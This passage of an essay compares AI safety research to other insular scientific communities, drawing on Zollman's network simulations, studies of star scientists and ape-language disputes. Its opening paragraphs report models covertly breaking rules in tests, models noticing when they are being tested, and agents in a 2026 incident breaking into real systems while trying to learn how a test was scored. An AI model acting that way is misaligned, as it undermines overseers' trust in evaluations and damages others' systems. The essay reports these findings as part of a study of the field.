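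Other researchers have measured rates instead of relying on anecdotes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in more than 180 test environments. Training against this behaviour reduced o3's rate from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The comparison provides a baseline, which Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. But the trained models also detected more often that they were being tested, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

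The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hit real systems, so critics can't attribute it to a fictional cover story about a company's secrets. However, METR's finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored resembles Terrace's explanation of Nim, who signed whatever brought him an orange. The analogy with apes fails on safety, because an agent that breaks into a company does damage whatever its aim, whereas nobody's safety depended on whether Nim understood grammar.

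In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported that Kanzi, a bonobo, responded correctly to 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. Understanding requests is different from producing sentences, and researchers still dispute what Kanzi's performance shows. But the result suggests that Terrace's good criticism of one claim about ape language led funders to give up too soon on a wider question. AI safety could suffer in the same way if exaggerated claims about scheming discredited the sound ones.

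### Large-scale studies of closed communities

Two cases chosen because critics had found fault with them can't show how often close-knit communities go wrong. Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2019) studied the question on a much larger scale in biomedicine. They collected 51,292 published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene, then checked them against a separate programme of automated experiments. The experiments agreed with claims from a single paper 19 per cent more often than expected by chance, and with claims from several papers 45.5 per cent more often, though the second figure could plausibly be from 22 to 74 per cent.

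They then examined the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Claims were less likely to hold up when they came from centralised communities, in which the same authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods, than when they came from independent teams with varied methods. This is the best evidence that overlapping authorship can matter, but a "community" here means the people who published on one drug and one gene, and each claim had fewer than three findings on average. The study also did not measure friendship or pressure to agree, and authors who share a faulty method will repeat its errors with or without either.

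"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the influence of star scientists by comparing the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialties whose stars lived on. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the specialty, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

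Few of the stars controlled journals or grants when they died, so direct obstruction probably hadn't kept outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Outsiders also entered less readily when the star's former collaborators held positions of power or formed a tight group. This reluctance resembles the deference McLean's respondents described, but the 8 per cent change is modest and does not show that the stars had been wrong. AI safety researchers could look for the same effect when a leader leaves a line of work, as Paul Christiano did when he joined the US government.

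### The case for some insularity

Close contact can by itself make a community give up a good idea too soon, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in computer simulations published in 2007 and 2010. The simulated scientists choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new method with an unknown one. In each round, they use the method they think is better, see the results of the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs. Using the familiar method produces no evidence about the new one, so if everyone abandons the new method, nobody will discover that it was better.

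Suppose five researchers sit in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours. The familiar method works half the time. The new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The true rate is 60 per cent, and everyone starts by giving two-to-one odds in favour of it. Each success multiplies those odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. Each researcher tries the new method ten times. Four of them get five successes and five failures, which leaves the odds unchanged. The fifth, Sam, is unlucky and gets two successes and eight failures, which divides the odds by about 11 (1.5⁶).

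If all five shared their results, everyone's odds would fall to about 0.18 to one, and all would drop the new method for good. In the ring, only Sam and the two neighbours drop it. The other two keep testing it, and if they average six successes in ten, each neighbour's odds return to two to one after three more rounds. The neighbours then start testing again, and Sam is persuaded again two rounds later. The ring takes longer to agree, but it reaches the right answer.

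Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in people's stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Something similar happened in AI, where most researchers expected little from neural networks for years, but a small group around Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on them with modest Canadian funding. If these three had agreed with the majority, modern AI might have arrived much later.

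Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor objected in 2017 that Zollman's effect appears only in a narrow range of cases. They varied his assumptions and found that sparse contact helps when learning is hard, either because the group is small, each researcher collects little data, or the two methods are nearly equal. In easier problems, fully connected groups are about as accurate as sparsely connected ones and reach the answer sooner. Zollman had found that sparse contact does harm when members are very stubborn, because they may disagree for too long.

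AI safety may fall within the narrow range, since it is a fairly small field working on hard questions with ambiguous results. But Zollman's argument supports separation between groups with different ideas, while the AI safety community is separated from outsiders and its own members are in close contact. Separation from mainstream machine learning may have protected the study of AI risk in the 2000s, when most academics dismissed it. Today, shared offices and forums make the community resemble the fully connected group, in which one discouraging result can put everyone off a promising method.

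The simulated scientists in Zollman's model also report their results honestly and face no social pressure to agree, so the model can't show whether a real group's agreement comes from evidence or from concurrence-seeking. Still, it suggests that a funder with three teams on one problem might ask them to work separately for the first six months and then exchange all their data.

These comparisons can't show whether AI is dangerous. Nobody yet knows whether string theory is right, and the ulcer researchers who agreed with one another were wrong. But the comparisons do give the AI safety field a reason to have separate teams check claims using different methods, and to reserve some funding for people who reject the majority's premise. The case for both is stronger for predictions about future AI than for claims about current models, which other researchers can test.
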